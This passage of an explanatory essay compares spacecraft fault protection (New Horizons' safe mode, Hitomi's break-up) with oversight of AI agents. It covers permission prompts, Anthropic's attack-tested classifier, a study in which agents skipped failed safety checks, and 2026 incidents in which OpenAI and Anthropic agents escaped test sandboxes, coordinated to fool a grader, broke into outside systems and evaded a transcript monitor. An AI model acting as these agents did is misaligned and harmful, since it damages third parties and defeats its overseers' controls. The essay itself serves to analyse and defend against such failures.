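Habit also tends to lead users to remove permission prompts rather than restore them. An uneventful week makes it easier to drop another prompt, and nothing reminds the user to bring the prompts back when the project changes from a hobby website to a payment system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers can set an agent's autonomy deliberately, rather than treat it as an inevitable result of greater capability.

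Anthropic's introduction of auto mode was closer to JPL's approach. The company measured errors on its employees' sessions, offered the mode as an option, and commissioned outside tests before making it the default. In one test, the safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had never received. Across both groups of attacks, the share the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

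Anthropic's situation still differs from JPL's in two important ways. First, Anthropic decided to widen the agent's authority, but its customers bear much of the loss if the agent destroys something. Second, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, although all the test results it had published came from Claude Code. An agent that handles email or documents can cause harm in different ways, and often has no version control to undo its mistakes.

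### When a new model replaces the old one

Whether authority comes from habit or from tests, it rests on evidence about a particular program. Suppose a programmer runs five sessions every working day for three months, or about 325 sessions, without a serious failure. At 95 percent confidence, the risk of a serious failure could still be as high as one in 108 per session. Perseverance's planner reached a similar bound with 384 plans over two years. But the planner's software hardly changed in that time, while the programmer's agent may already be running on a different model. Anthropic's publication from the spring refers to Claude Opus 4.6, and by August the company was recommending Claude Opus 5 for long tasks.

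Some of the old model's record still applies to the new one, because the same company trained both, probably in similar ways, and the tools around them may not have changed. But the user cannot know how much of it applies. A more capable model may make fewer simple mistakes but also find more ways around an obstacle that would have stopped its predecessor, including ways the user would not have approved.

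Users seem to carry their trust in a coding agent over from one model to the next. Anthropic found that the longest turns in Claude Code, those at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models cannot be the only cause, and suggests that users were gradually coming to trust the product. This is weak evidence that trust carries over, because the user base was growing quickly and the trend concerns only one turn in a thousand. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

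Agents do have one advantage over spacecraft here because there are so many of them. If a thousand programmers each run five sessions in a day, that is 5,000 sessions, about 13 times the planner's 384 plans. A developer that monitors its product can therefore detect a common failure in a new model within days. It is less likely to notice a failure that occurs only in unusual projects, and some users will already have suffered damage by the time it detects a failure.

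Developers can also repeat the same tests before each release, as JPL's engineers did when they changed the planner. The tests have to be large enough, because with only 52 real overeager actions, a rise from nine misses to twelve could easily be chance. The classifier needs retesting too, because it is also a language model that Anthropic revises and replaces.

### Approving plans, or only irreversible actions

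An agent can ask for fewer approvals if the user approves a plan instead of each step. Claude Code can write a plan and wait for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 percent of these plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts, which suggests they read the plans more carefully. A plan is also easier to judge than a single step, because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

But a user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so the figure does not show that people notice dangers in plans. The classifier could check that the agent keeps to the approved plan, but it already has trouble judging how far a user's consent extends. If the plan only says "tidy up the old branches", the classifier may treat that as permission to delete branches that other people are using. To prevent this, the plan would have to name every risky step in advance, which is often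 impossible.

The other option is for the agent to ask only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build agents on its models. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the illustrative task would contain eight irreversible actions. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 40 minutes, with much less fatigue than from answering 1,000 prompts.

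Oktenli (2026) makes a similar proposal for satellites in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*. He accepts that people cannot approve every small correction to an orbit, and proposes that operators authorise small, reversible manoeuvres in advance and require stronger evidence, coordination or new human approval for larger ones. He would also reduce the software's authority when its data is old or its models disagree. Similarly, a coding agent could ask for approval more often when it cannot tell whether a database is live.

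Irreversible actions are hard to identify. Claude judged each call in the sample from its context alone, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying data. Whether a deletion can be undone depends on whether a backup exists, which the command does not show. Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that his data was gone. Mistaking an irreversible deletion for a reversible one is more dangerous, because the software would then delete the only copy without asking.

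Some losses also build up from steps that look reversible. An agent might copy customer records into a temporary file, which is easy to delete, and later upload that file to a public site. A reviewer prompted before the upload would catch this only if they knew what the file contained.

Still, this option uses people's attention much better than asking about every command. It works best when developers also limit damage in other ways, such as backups and accounts that cannot change live data. Fewer actions are then irreversible, and the remaining prompts concern decisions that deserve several minutes of thought.

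### Legal demands for human oversight

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but its study of the testers supports the argument.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not generally require such approvals either. It requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The article sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, it requires in most cases that two people separately confirm a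 match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before they were due to take effect. For systems in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review explains. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it is now 2 August 2028. A coding agent used to build an ordinary website would not normally count as high-risk.

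Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The voluntary framework recommends that organisations decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones, and that they check whether this oversight remains effective.

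## Stopping when something is wrong: New Horizons in 2015 and AI agents in 2026

Anyone who oversees an AI agent needs a way to stop it, but an agent that acts every few seconds may have to stop itself before a person notices a problem. Spacecraft also need to stop on their own, because they are too far away for operators to respond in time, and they do so by entering safe mode. In July 2015, New Horizons, the first spacecraft to visit Pluto, entered safe mode ten days before its only pass.

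### Three days to recover

The flyby depended on one command sequence, which covered nine days and took years to prepare. According to *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning* (Bowman, 2023), the ground team at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland stored the sequence in the backup computer's permanent memory on 3 July. The next day the team sent it to the main computer, which was already compressing earlier data to free up space for the flyby, and the processor could not do both jobs at once.

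As a result, the main computer's "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is running, stopped. Fault protection switched control to the backup computer, dropped the current command sequence and entered safe mode, with the spacecraft spinning five times a minute. At 1:54 p.m. Maryland time, the controllers lost the spacecraft's signal.

The controllers first checked the antenna station on Earth, where most such problems arise, and found nothing wrong. Engineers then saw from the last telemetry that the two jobs had overlapped. Brian Bauer, who had programmed the automatic recovery, predicted that the backup computer would send a signal within 60 to 90 minutes, according to *How NASA's Mission to Pluto Was Nearly Lost*, a Nautilus extract from a book by the mission's leader, Alan Stern, and David Grinspoon. The signal came after 77 minutes. Radio signals took almost four and a half hours to reach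 Earth, so New Horizons had already been transmitting from its backup computer for about three hours when the controllers lost contact.

NASA concluded that no hardware or software had failed and that the cause was a timing flaw in the commands. Fault protection only had to detect that the heartbeat was missing, not why, and put the spacecraft into a state where people could investigate.

The team had until 7 July, when the flyby sequence was due to start. A command and its reply took about nine hours, which left time for four exchanges. The team planned to use three and keep one in reserve. It first restored normal communications, which raised the data rate about a hundredfold. Next it switched back to the main computer, which nobody had ever done in flight. Finally it replaced the files that the restart had erased, some of which had been on board since December.

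Engineers tested each step on a hardware simulator before sending it. They had built a second simulator in 2008, partly from leftover parts, and Stern and Grinspoon write that the recovery would have taken days longer without it.

Stern decided not to save any observations due before 7 July, so that the team could concentrate on the flyby. The sequence started on time. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) reports that the mission had lost 2 days, 22 hours and 38 minutes of normal activity and 30 of the 496 observations planned from 4 July until the end of the close approach. None of the 30 was essential. Most had a better equivalent later in the flyby, but a sensitive search for small moons did not.

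Accounts differ on whether the mission also lost data because the compression was interrupted. Stern and Grinspoon write that the team saved all 63 of the images involved. Bowman, who managed the mission's operations, writes that part of one set of observations was permanently lost.

The recovery was fast partly because the team had prepared for one. It had estimated that an unfamiliar fault would take about four days to fix, so it scheduled the flyby sequence to begin four days before most of the essential observations. It had also practised with cards that described faults. Some cards had instructions for an experienced member to pretend to be on holiday without internet, so that a colleague had to take over.

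### What the monitors check and why the safe state is safe

New Horizons detects faults with a list of rules. Each rule has a limit and a length of time, and takes effect only if a reading stays beyond the limit for that long, according to Fountain, Kusnierkiewicz and colleagues (2007) in *The New Horizons Spacecraft*. A longer wait prevents false alarms from a noisy sensor but delays the response to a real fault. The spacecraft had 126 rules at launch. Hersman, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in an article also titled *The New Horizons Spacecraft*, put the number at about 170.

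Some limits are fixed, while the software calculates others. To detect a fuel leak, for example, it uses the ideal gas law, *pV = nRT*. The tank contains liquid fuel and a fixed amount of helium, so the software can calculate the helium's volume *V* from the pressure *p* and temperature *T*. If the helium takes up more room than expected, some fuel is missing. A fixed pressure limit would be less reliable because pressure also changes with temperature.

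For most processors, the heartbeat is a value in the telemetry that switches between zero and one. If the value stays the same for too long, the processor has probably frozen. The main computer needs a different check because it runs the fault-protection software. A separate unit that distributes power monitors the computer's activity and switches to the backup if it stops.

When a rule takes effect, the software can run commands to correct the fault, send a radio tone that alerts the operators, or put the spacecraft into one of two safe states. In the usual safe state, the spacecraft points its main antenna at Earth and communicates at only about 10 bits per second. If it can't work out where Earth is, it points the antenna at the Sun and sends a tone that signals a critical fault. From Pluto, Earth is always close to the Sun in the sky, so the antenna still points roughly toward Earth.

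Waiting like this is safe for several reasons. The spin keeps the antenna steady with little use of the thrusters. The generator runs on the heat of decaying plutonium, so it works whichever way the spacecraft faces. At Pluto it supplied about 200 watts, more than the roughly 158 watts the Earth-pointing state needs. There was also almost nothing nearby to hit. But New Horizons was still approaching Pluto at more than 750,000 miles a day, so safe mode could protect the spacecraft but not the flyby.

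### When stopping would lose the mission

If New Horizons had entered safe mode during the 22 hours around its closest approach, the flyby would have been over before the ground team could help. Its engineers therefore gave it an "encounter mode", in which fault protection tries to correct every fault and continue the command sequence. JPL asks for similar behaviour when a probe brakes into orbit around a planet.

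In encounter mode, a computer restart would have meant losing about seven minutes, according to Lakdawalla's notes from a NASA briefing. The team planned every essential observation at least twice, far enough apart that a single restart would not spoil both. On 12 and 13 July, the team also had New Horizons send home a sample of the best data so far, in case the spacecraft did not survive.

Continuing through a fault can damage a spacecraft, so the engineers limited encounter mode to the nine days of the flyby sequence. If the command to leave encounter mode had failed, a timer would have ended it and made safe mode available again. Rogers and Flanigan, in *New Horizons Encounter Rehearsal Planning and Execution*, also describe two in-flight rehearsals, a 22-hour one in 2012 and a longer one in 2013. Both left out the observations that looked back towards the Sun, which could have damaged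 the instruments.

Safe mode can also cause damage. On 26 March 2016, about five weeks after launch, the Japanese X-ray satellite Hitomi broke apart when its automatic recovery made it spin faster. It had cost $273 million, according to *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?* in Scientific American.

Hitomi's motion sensors wrongly indicated that the satellite was rotating. A reaction wheel, a heavy wheel that turns a satellite by spinning the other way, sped up to cancel this rotation and so caused a real one. According to The Register (2016), the software ignored data that would have exposed the mistake, which came from the star tracker, a camera that works out the satellite's orientation from the stars. The wheel kept speeding up until it neared its limit, and the satellite then entered safe mode.

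In safe mode, Hitomi fired its thrusters to turn its solar panels towards the Sun. But one of the new thruster settings the ground team had uploaded on 28 February was wrong (Spaceflight Now's *Attitude control failures led to break-up of Japanese astronomy satellite*). Each firing made the satellite spin faster, until the solar panels and other parts tore off.

Hitomi might have survived if it had stopped earlier. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* reports that the designers chose not to trigger safe mode when the software rejected star-tracker data for a long time, because they wanted to avoid unnecessary interruptions. They left the decision to the ground team. The satellite then passed over ground stations three times while its telemetry showed the problem, but the engineers had no instructions for this case and did not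 respond. An earlier stop would still have depended on the thruster settings, because a spacecraft can reach a safe state only if the commands that take it there are correct.

### Agents that continue after a safety check fails

Some warning signs in an AI agent are easy to monitor, such as how much it has spent or how often it has repeated itself. Yu, Carroll and Bentley, whose experiment included the request to delete a patient's record, treated three identical tool calls in a row as a sign that an agent was stuck. In one harmless task, an agent calculated an average correctly, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues propose software that would end such a run, but they tested it only on recordings of past runs.

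A monitor that looks for repetition would miss an agent that makes steady progress on something it should not be doing, as happened when agents broke into real systems during security tests in 2026. To catch that, a monitor must track which safety conditions apply to each action and check whether they still hold.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when one of those conditions cannot be met. The researchers gave agents 12 kinds of task that involved changing files, uploading files or querying a database. The written instructions for each task included a protective step, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a report for sensitive information before uploading it, or checking access rights before running a query. The researchers then made the service that performed this step fail.

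An agent could respond safely by trying again, finding an equivalent protection or stopping. Ma and colleagues counted a "security downgrade" when the agent took the sensitive action without the protection. They judged this from the files, uploads and queries rather than the agent's own report.

The first experiment had 756 runs with seven models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. When the researchers targeted the protective service, agents downgraded after the failure in 41 of 249 completed runs. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped it from the start in 25 of 36. Even when every service worked, agents acted without the required protection in a third of runs, so the failures worsened an existing problem.

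A second experiment, with four of the models and 1,296 runs, varied the number of failures and how the service reported them. It produced 314 downgrades. The agent still completed the task in 284 of them (90 percent), so someone who checked only whether the report had been uploaded would have seen a success.

Clearer error messages did not help much. The agents went ahead about equally often whether the service reported that the check had failed, was incomplete or had an unknown result. In 68 runs, an agent continued even after a verification tool confirmed that the protection was missing. Repeated failures made some models worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro had downgrades in 7 of 36 runs when the researchers planned one failure and in 20 of 36 when they planned three. Qwen Plus showed no such increase.

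The model decided on every downgrade after it had received the error, so none was a tool call it had already sent. The agents seem to have treated a failed safety check like any other obstacle to the task. On New Horizons, a missing heartbeat led to a fixed response that no planner could override. The study did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave better or worse.

THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had drafted a code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if it could finish only by working around the rules. When the scanner failed, an agent that followed this code would have left the report where it was. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it first, so nobody can yet tell how well models would follow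 it. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so developers also need a way to stop an agent without its cooperation.

### Enforcing the check without ending the task

Ma and colleagues built such a control, called ARGUS, which sits between the agent and its tools. ARGUS has a list of conditions for each kind of sensitive action, and these conditions stay the same however often the agent changes its plan.

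Before a file upload, for example, ARGUS checks for proof that a scan succeeded and that someone authorised the upload. It ties this proof to the file's exact contents and destination, so the proof becomes invalid if the agent edits the file after the scan. ARGUS can also test an agent's new plan on copies of the files. A plan that edits a file and then backs it up fails this test because the backup would not contain the original. Even after a plan passes, ARGUS checks the conditions again just before each action.

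In 864 runs with four models, the researchers compared no defence, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on how to continue safely. There were 97 cases of lost protection without a defence and none in the 576 runs with one. This is not very surprising, because a gate that checks every sensitive action should let none through unprotected. The gate worked on these tasks, but a tool that bypassed ARGUS would not have this protection.

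The larger difference between the two defences was in how many tasks the agents completed. When the protective service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with blocking alone and 35 of 35 with guidance. Without any defence, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but the protection was still intact in only seven of those 30. A developer who looked only at completed tasks could easily conclude that the defence had made the agent worse.

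### Language models in process plants

Chemical plants have long had automatic safety systems, so engineers there can let a language model attempt a recovery without depending on it to succeed. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model suggests how to respond to a fault, other software checks the suggestion, and a conventional safety system takes over if no acceptable plan appears in time.

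Suppose a reactor is overheating because its cooling system is partly blocked. The model receives details of the fault and facts about the plant, such as how the equipment is connected and which limits apply. It might suggest a lower target temperature. A simulation then shows that the cooling system is already running at its maximum and cannot reach that temperature. The software rejects the suggestion and returns the reason to the model, which may suggest slowing the flow of material through the reactor instead. The plant's ordinary controllers keep running throughout.

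The number of attempts the model gets depends on how long each check takes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, distinguishes two kinds of check. Software can look up almost instantly whether a valve exists or whether the plant may move from one operating state to another, so the model can have many attempts. A simulation takes longer and allows only a few. The paper advises against using a language model at all where a plant must respond within milliseconds, or where fixed rules already cover the likely faults.

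Vyas and colleagues tested the design with two small OpenAI models in simulations of a mixing unit and a reactor. They report that it found valid recovery actions in the time available. They have not shown that it works in a real plant, where the description of the equipment may be incomplete. As on EO-1, the check could also lack any limit that the description omits.

The design resembles JPL's use of Claude to plan rover drives, since the model can only propose an action. But here software approves the proposal, and the plant can't wait a day for an answer. The design therefore needs a fallback that engineers worked out beforehand, such as closing certain valves and switching off the heat. Most AI agents have no predetermined fallback of this kind.

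### Halfway through a payment or a data migration

Suppose an agent is paying a supplier's invoice, and the connection fails after it has sent the instruction to the bank, so it is unclear whether the bank made the payment. If the software halts the agent now, the supplier may go unpaid, and if another agent later restarts the task, it may pay twice. Stopping is safe only if someone can find out what happened. The usual solution is to give each payment a unique reference before sending it, so that the bank can recognise a repeated instruction and ignore it.

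A data migration, which moves records from one system to another, has a similar problem. If an agent copies each customer's account to a new database and immediately deletes the original, stopping halfway leaves neither database complete. A safer plan is to copy everything, compare the two databases, switch the website to the new one, and delete the old records weeks later. The website then works wherever the agent stops, although changes customers make during copying still have to reach the new database.

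A checkpoint is a saved state that software can return to later, and returning to it is called a rollback. How much a rollback helps depends on what the agent was doing.

| Interrupted work | What a halt may leave behind | What a rollback can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code under version control | Half-finished changes | The last saved version of the code |
| Changing one database in a single transaction | Nothing, because the database discards an unfinished transaction | No rollback to a checkpoint is necessary |
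| Moving records between two databases | Records split between them | Both databases as they were at the checkpoint, without later changes |
| Paying an invoice | A payment that may have gone through | The agent's own records, but not the money |
| Emailing customers | Messages that some customers have read | Nothing outside the agent's own system |

A rollback can cause a new error. If an agent pays an invoice at 12:05 and someone then restores the company's database to its noon state, the invoice appears unpaid even though the money has gone. The company has to compare its records with the bank's before any agent resumes work. ARGUS does not handle this. If a step in a recovery plan fails, ARGUS cancels the remaining steps and reports which steps the agent completed, but it does not guarantee that changes across several systems succeed or fail together.

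Halting the model may not stop everything it started. A program may still be running in the background, or a rented server may still be costing money. New Horizons entered safe mode by running a prepared set of commands that put its equipment into a known configuration. A similar routine for an agent could stop the programs the agent started, withdraw its access to other systems, record which steps it finished and alert a person. Software outside the model should run this routine, because the model may be the part that has gone wrong. Developers also have to test the routine after every relevant change. Hitomi's safe mode, for example, failed because of a setting that was four weeks old.

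Someone then has to deal with the halted agent. Dozens of people gave up a holiday weekend to recover New Horizons, and they knew exactly what the spacecraft had been doing. Agents often share the same services, so one failure can stop many of them at once. Ma and colleagues describe how an attacker could cause such a failure on purpose, by using up a company's allowance of requests to a scanning service so that its agents can no longer scan their files. If all those agents stop safely, nothing leaks, but the attacker has still halted their work, and each user has to find out how far the task had got.

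## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents during security tests

Before AI developers release a model, they test how well it can break into computers so they can decide which safeguards it needs. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, because these would hide what the model can do. The safety of the test then depends on the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can attack only practice targets. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet during such tests and broke into the computers of outside organisations.

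### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be working on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent has to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. Some of these are impossible because the specified weakness does not lead to the flag.

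The agents had no direct internet connection and were not supposed to communicate. But they all downloaded software from one internal server, which did not isolate its users from one another. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on it, and in late June agents took control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

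On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI's responders then discovered that agents had taken it over. The responders rebuilt the server and blocked the weakness the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI writes that its incident response leaders had not yet recognised the significance of the messages. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board and reached the internet through another flaw in the same server.

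OpenAI later let three outside researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Two of the researchers came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

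The attack grew out of the agents' misunderstanding of how they would be graded. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task without attacking anything. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a grader to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped to find details of it at Hugging Face.

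Wijk and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 percent and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the theft of answers. The two motives cannot be separated cleanly, because they overlapped and the researchers had no time to check the classifications in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the others.

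Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Another refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible. It found the connection on 20 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research systems.

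Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards. The first two columns of this table therefore come mainly from OpenAI's account, and the last is inferred from it.

| Safeguard | What existed | What failed or was absent | What would have had to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authority | Tests in a sandbox before any release | Neither report describes a small trial before OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents | A few agents run first, and reviewers look for the behaviour of May and June |
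| Constraint checks | Limits on network access | The shared server gave agents a way around the limits; the hacking filters were off on purpose | No shared service can carry messages between agents or connect them to the internet |
| Safe state | Staff could stop a run | Staff let the run continue on 27 June, and no automatic stop intervened | An agent that crosses the boundary triggers a pause |
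| Sign-off | OpenAI approved the restart on 7 July | Leaders did not recognise what the messages meant | The people who approve a restart know what the agents did and have grounds for refusing |

A small trial might have missed the problem, because a message board is of little use to a few agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a larger allowance for reasoning, and a small trial would have given them less. The best warning was the earlier behaviour, which OpenAI had already seen.

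Stopping would have been easy at first, because a developer that halts a test before the agents get out loses only some results, whereas halting an agent halfway through a payment can leave problems to fix. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had an alert and did not stop the run.

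### Anthropic's agents and the open internet

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August it found a fourth, in transcripts that the review had missed. A search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden flag. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

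In the earliest incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine. In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target because the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model broke into neighbouring systems, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

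Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked login details, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

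### Why the models went on

Anthropic first described the incidents as mainly operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. TechSpot quotes the company as saying its models are not "perfectly aligned".

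The strongest evidence for biased reasoning comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, separately and without the rest of the session. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps.

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from a point just before it committed to publishing the package, and added evidence that the internet was real. In 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, the model then wrote that its target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original plan only when it received an explicit message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

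Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise gave it permission to attack. In replays, it contacted the real site about 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate, but a notice on the company's system forbidding access cut it to 23 percent, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command that let it end a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time within four turns of losing its target. In the original run, which had no such command, the model's decision to stop was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which the model had recognised the real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs.

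These experiments test how the models respond to particular changes, but they cannot settle what a model actually believed. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found only weak hints of doubts that the model did not write down. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

| Safeguard | What existed | What failed or was absent | What would have had to be true |
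|---|---|---|---|
| Staged authority | Tests in a sandbox before release | The sandbox was open to the internet | Someone checks from inside the sandbox that it is closed before the run starts |
| Constraint checks | A sentence in the instructions about having no internet | The sentence was false, and no software blocked outside systems | Software outside the model blocks every address that is not part of the exercise |
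| Safe state | A command for giving up, in the Opus 4.6 exercise | The command did not work | The command works, and the run ends automatically if the target disappears |
| Sign-off | None during the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours | No person reviewed the move to a new target | The software asks a person before the agent contacts an unlisted system |

A reminder in the instructions would have been a poor substitute for an enforced rule. When Anthropic told Mythos 5 to stay within the named systems, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had received, but only 40 percent of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted more than a thousand actions.

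A second model could have checked the actions and blocked some of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. The classifier's instructions allow normal hacking exercises, and the research model's attack looked like one.

Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it read the model's reasoning and accepted its claim that everything was simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half of them. This result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from the auto-mode classifier.

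### Failures that spacecraft engineers would recognise

Several of these mistakes have close equivalents in spaceflight. Anthropic's open network and the thruster setting that helped destroy Hitomi were both configuration errors that a test of the actual system could have exposed. The broken command for giving up was also avoidable. Perseverance's engineers, by contrast, practised switching off the onboard planner in its first trial on Mars, before the planner controlled any moving hardware.

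Like the dummy activities in that trial, the sandbox was supposed to let software make decisions that could not damage anything. In both companies' tests, the software had the freedom suited to a harmless trial, but its actions had real effects.

OpenAI's restart is a less obvious case, because space teams are also sometimes willing to restart before they understand a fault, as EO-1's team was after the data recorder switched off. But EO-1 still had its original flight software to protect it from the planner, whereas OpenAI restarted within days with the same shared server between the agents and the internet.

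OpenAI had repaired the weakness it knew about, but the agents looked for another way out and found flaws that the server's manufacturer had not known about. The repair would have been a sensible response to an ordinary fault, such as a leaking valve, where nothing is searching for a way around it. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each purpose, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent out.

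Anthropic believes that a properly closed sandbox would have prevented all four of its incidents. A closed sandbox would not help where an agent needs the internet to do its job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given access to the live internet and took unauthorised actions there.

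### Agents that share what they find

Engineers can often treat faults in separate parts of a spacecraft as independent. OpenAI's agents were also separate, but they shared their discoveries. A barrier that nearly always holds against one agent may not hold against a thousand. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 percent. An agent that succeeds can then share its method on a message board, which can let all the others out.

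The agents also took actions that helped the group but would not have benefited an agent working alone, so testing one agent at a time would not reveal this behavior. Some ended their own runs early, or risked crashing them, to send back information about the grader. One agent that had nearly used up its budget passed its notes to another with the same task and a far larger budget. The second agent then assigned work to hundreds of others.

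The agents developed a form of sign-off. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. But a different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, then went ahead. Approval from another copy of the same model is a weak check anyway, because the copies are likely to share the same faults.

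Anthropic found no coordination in its four incidents, so fixing the message board would not have prevented them. Fixing biased reasoning might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because many of them wrote plainly that they were doing something wrong.

### Agents that judge whether a test is real

A spacecraft's flight software runs the same way on a simulator as in space, apart from differences in the data it receives. It does not check whether a command will move a real antenna and allow riskier actions if it won't. Simulator tests are therefore informative about flight.

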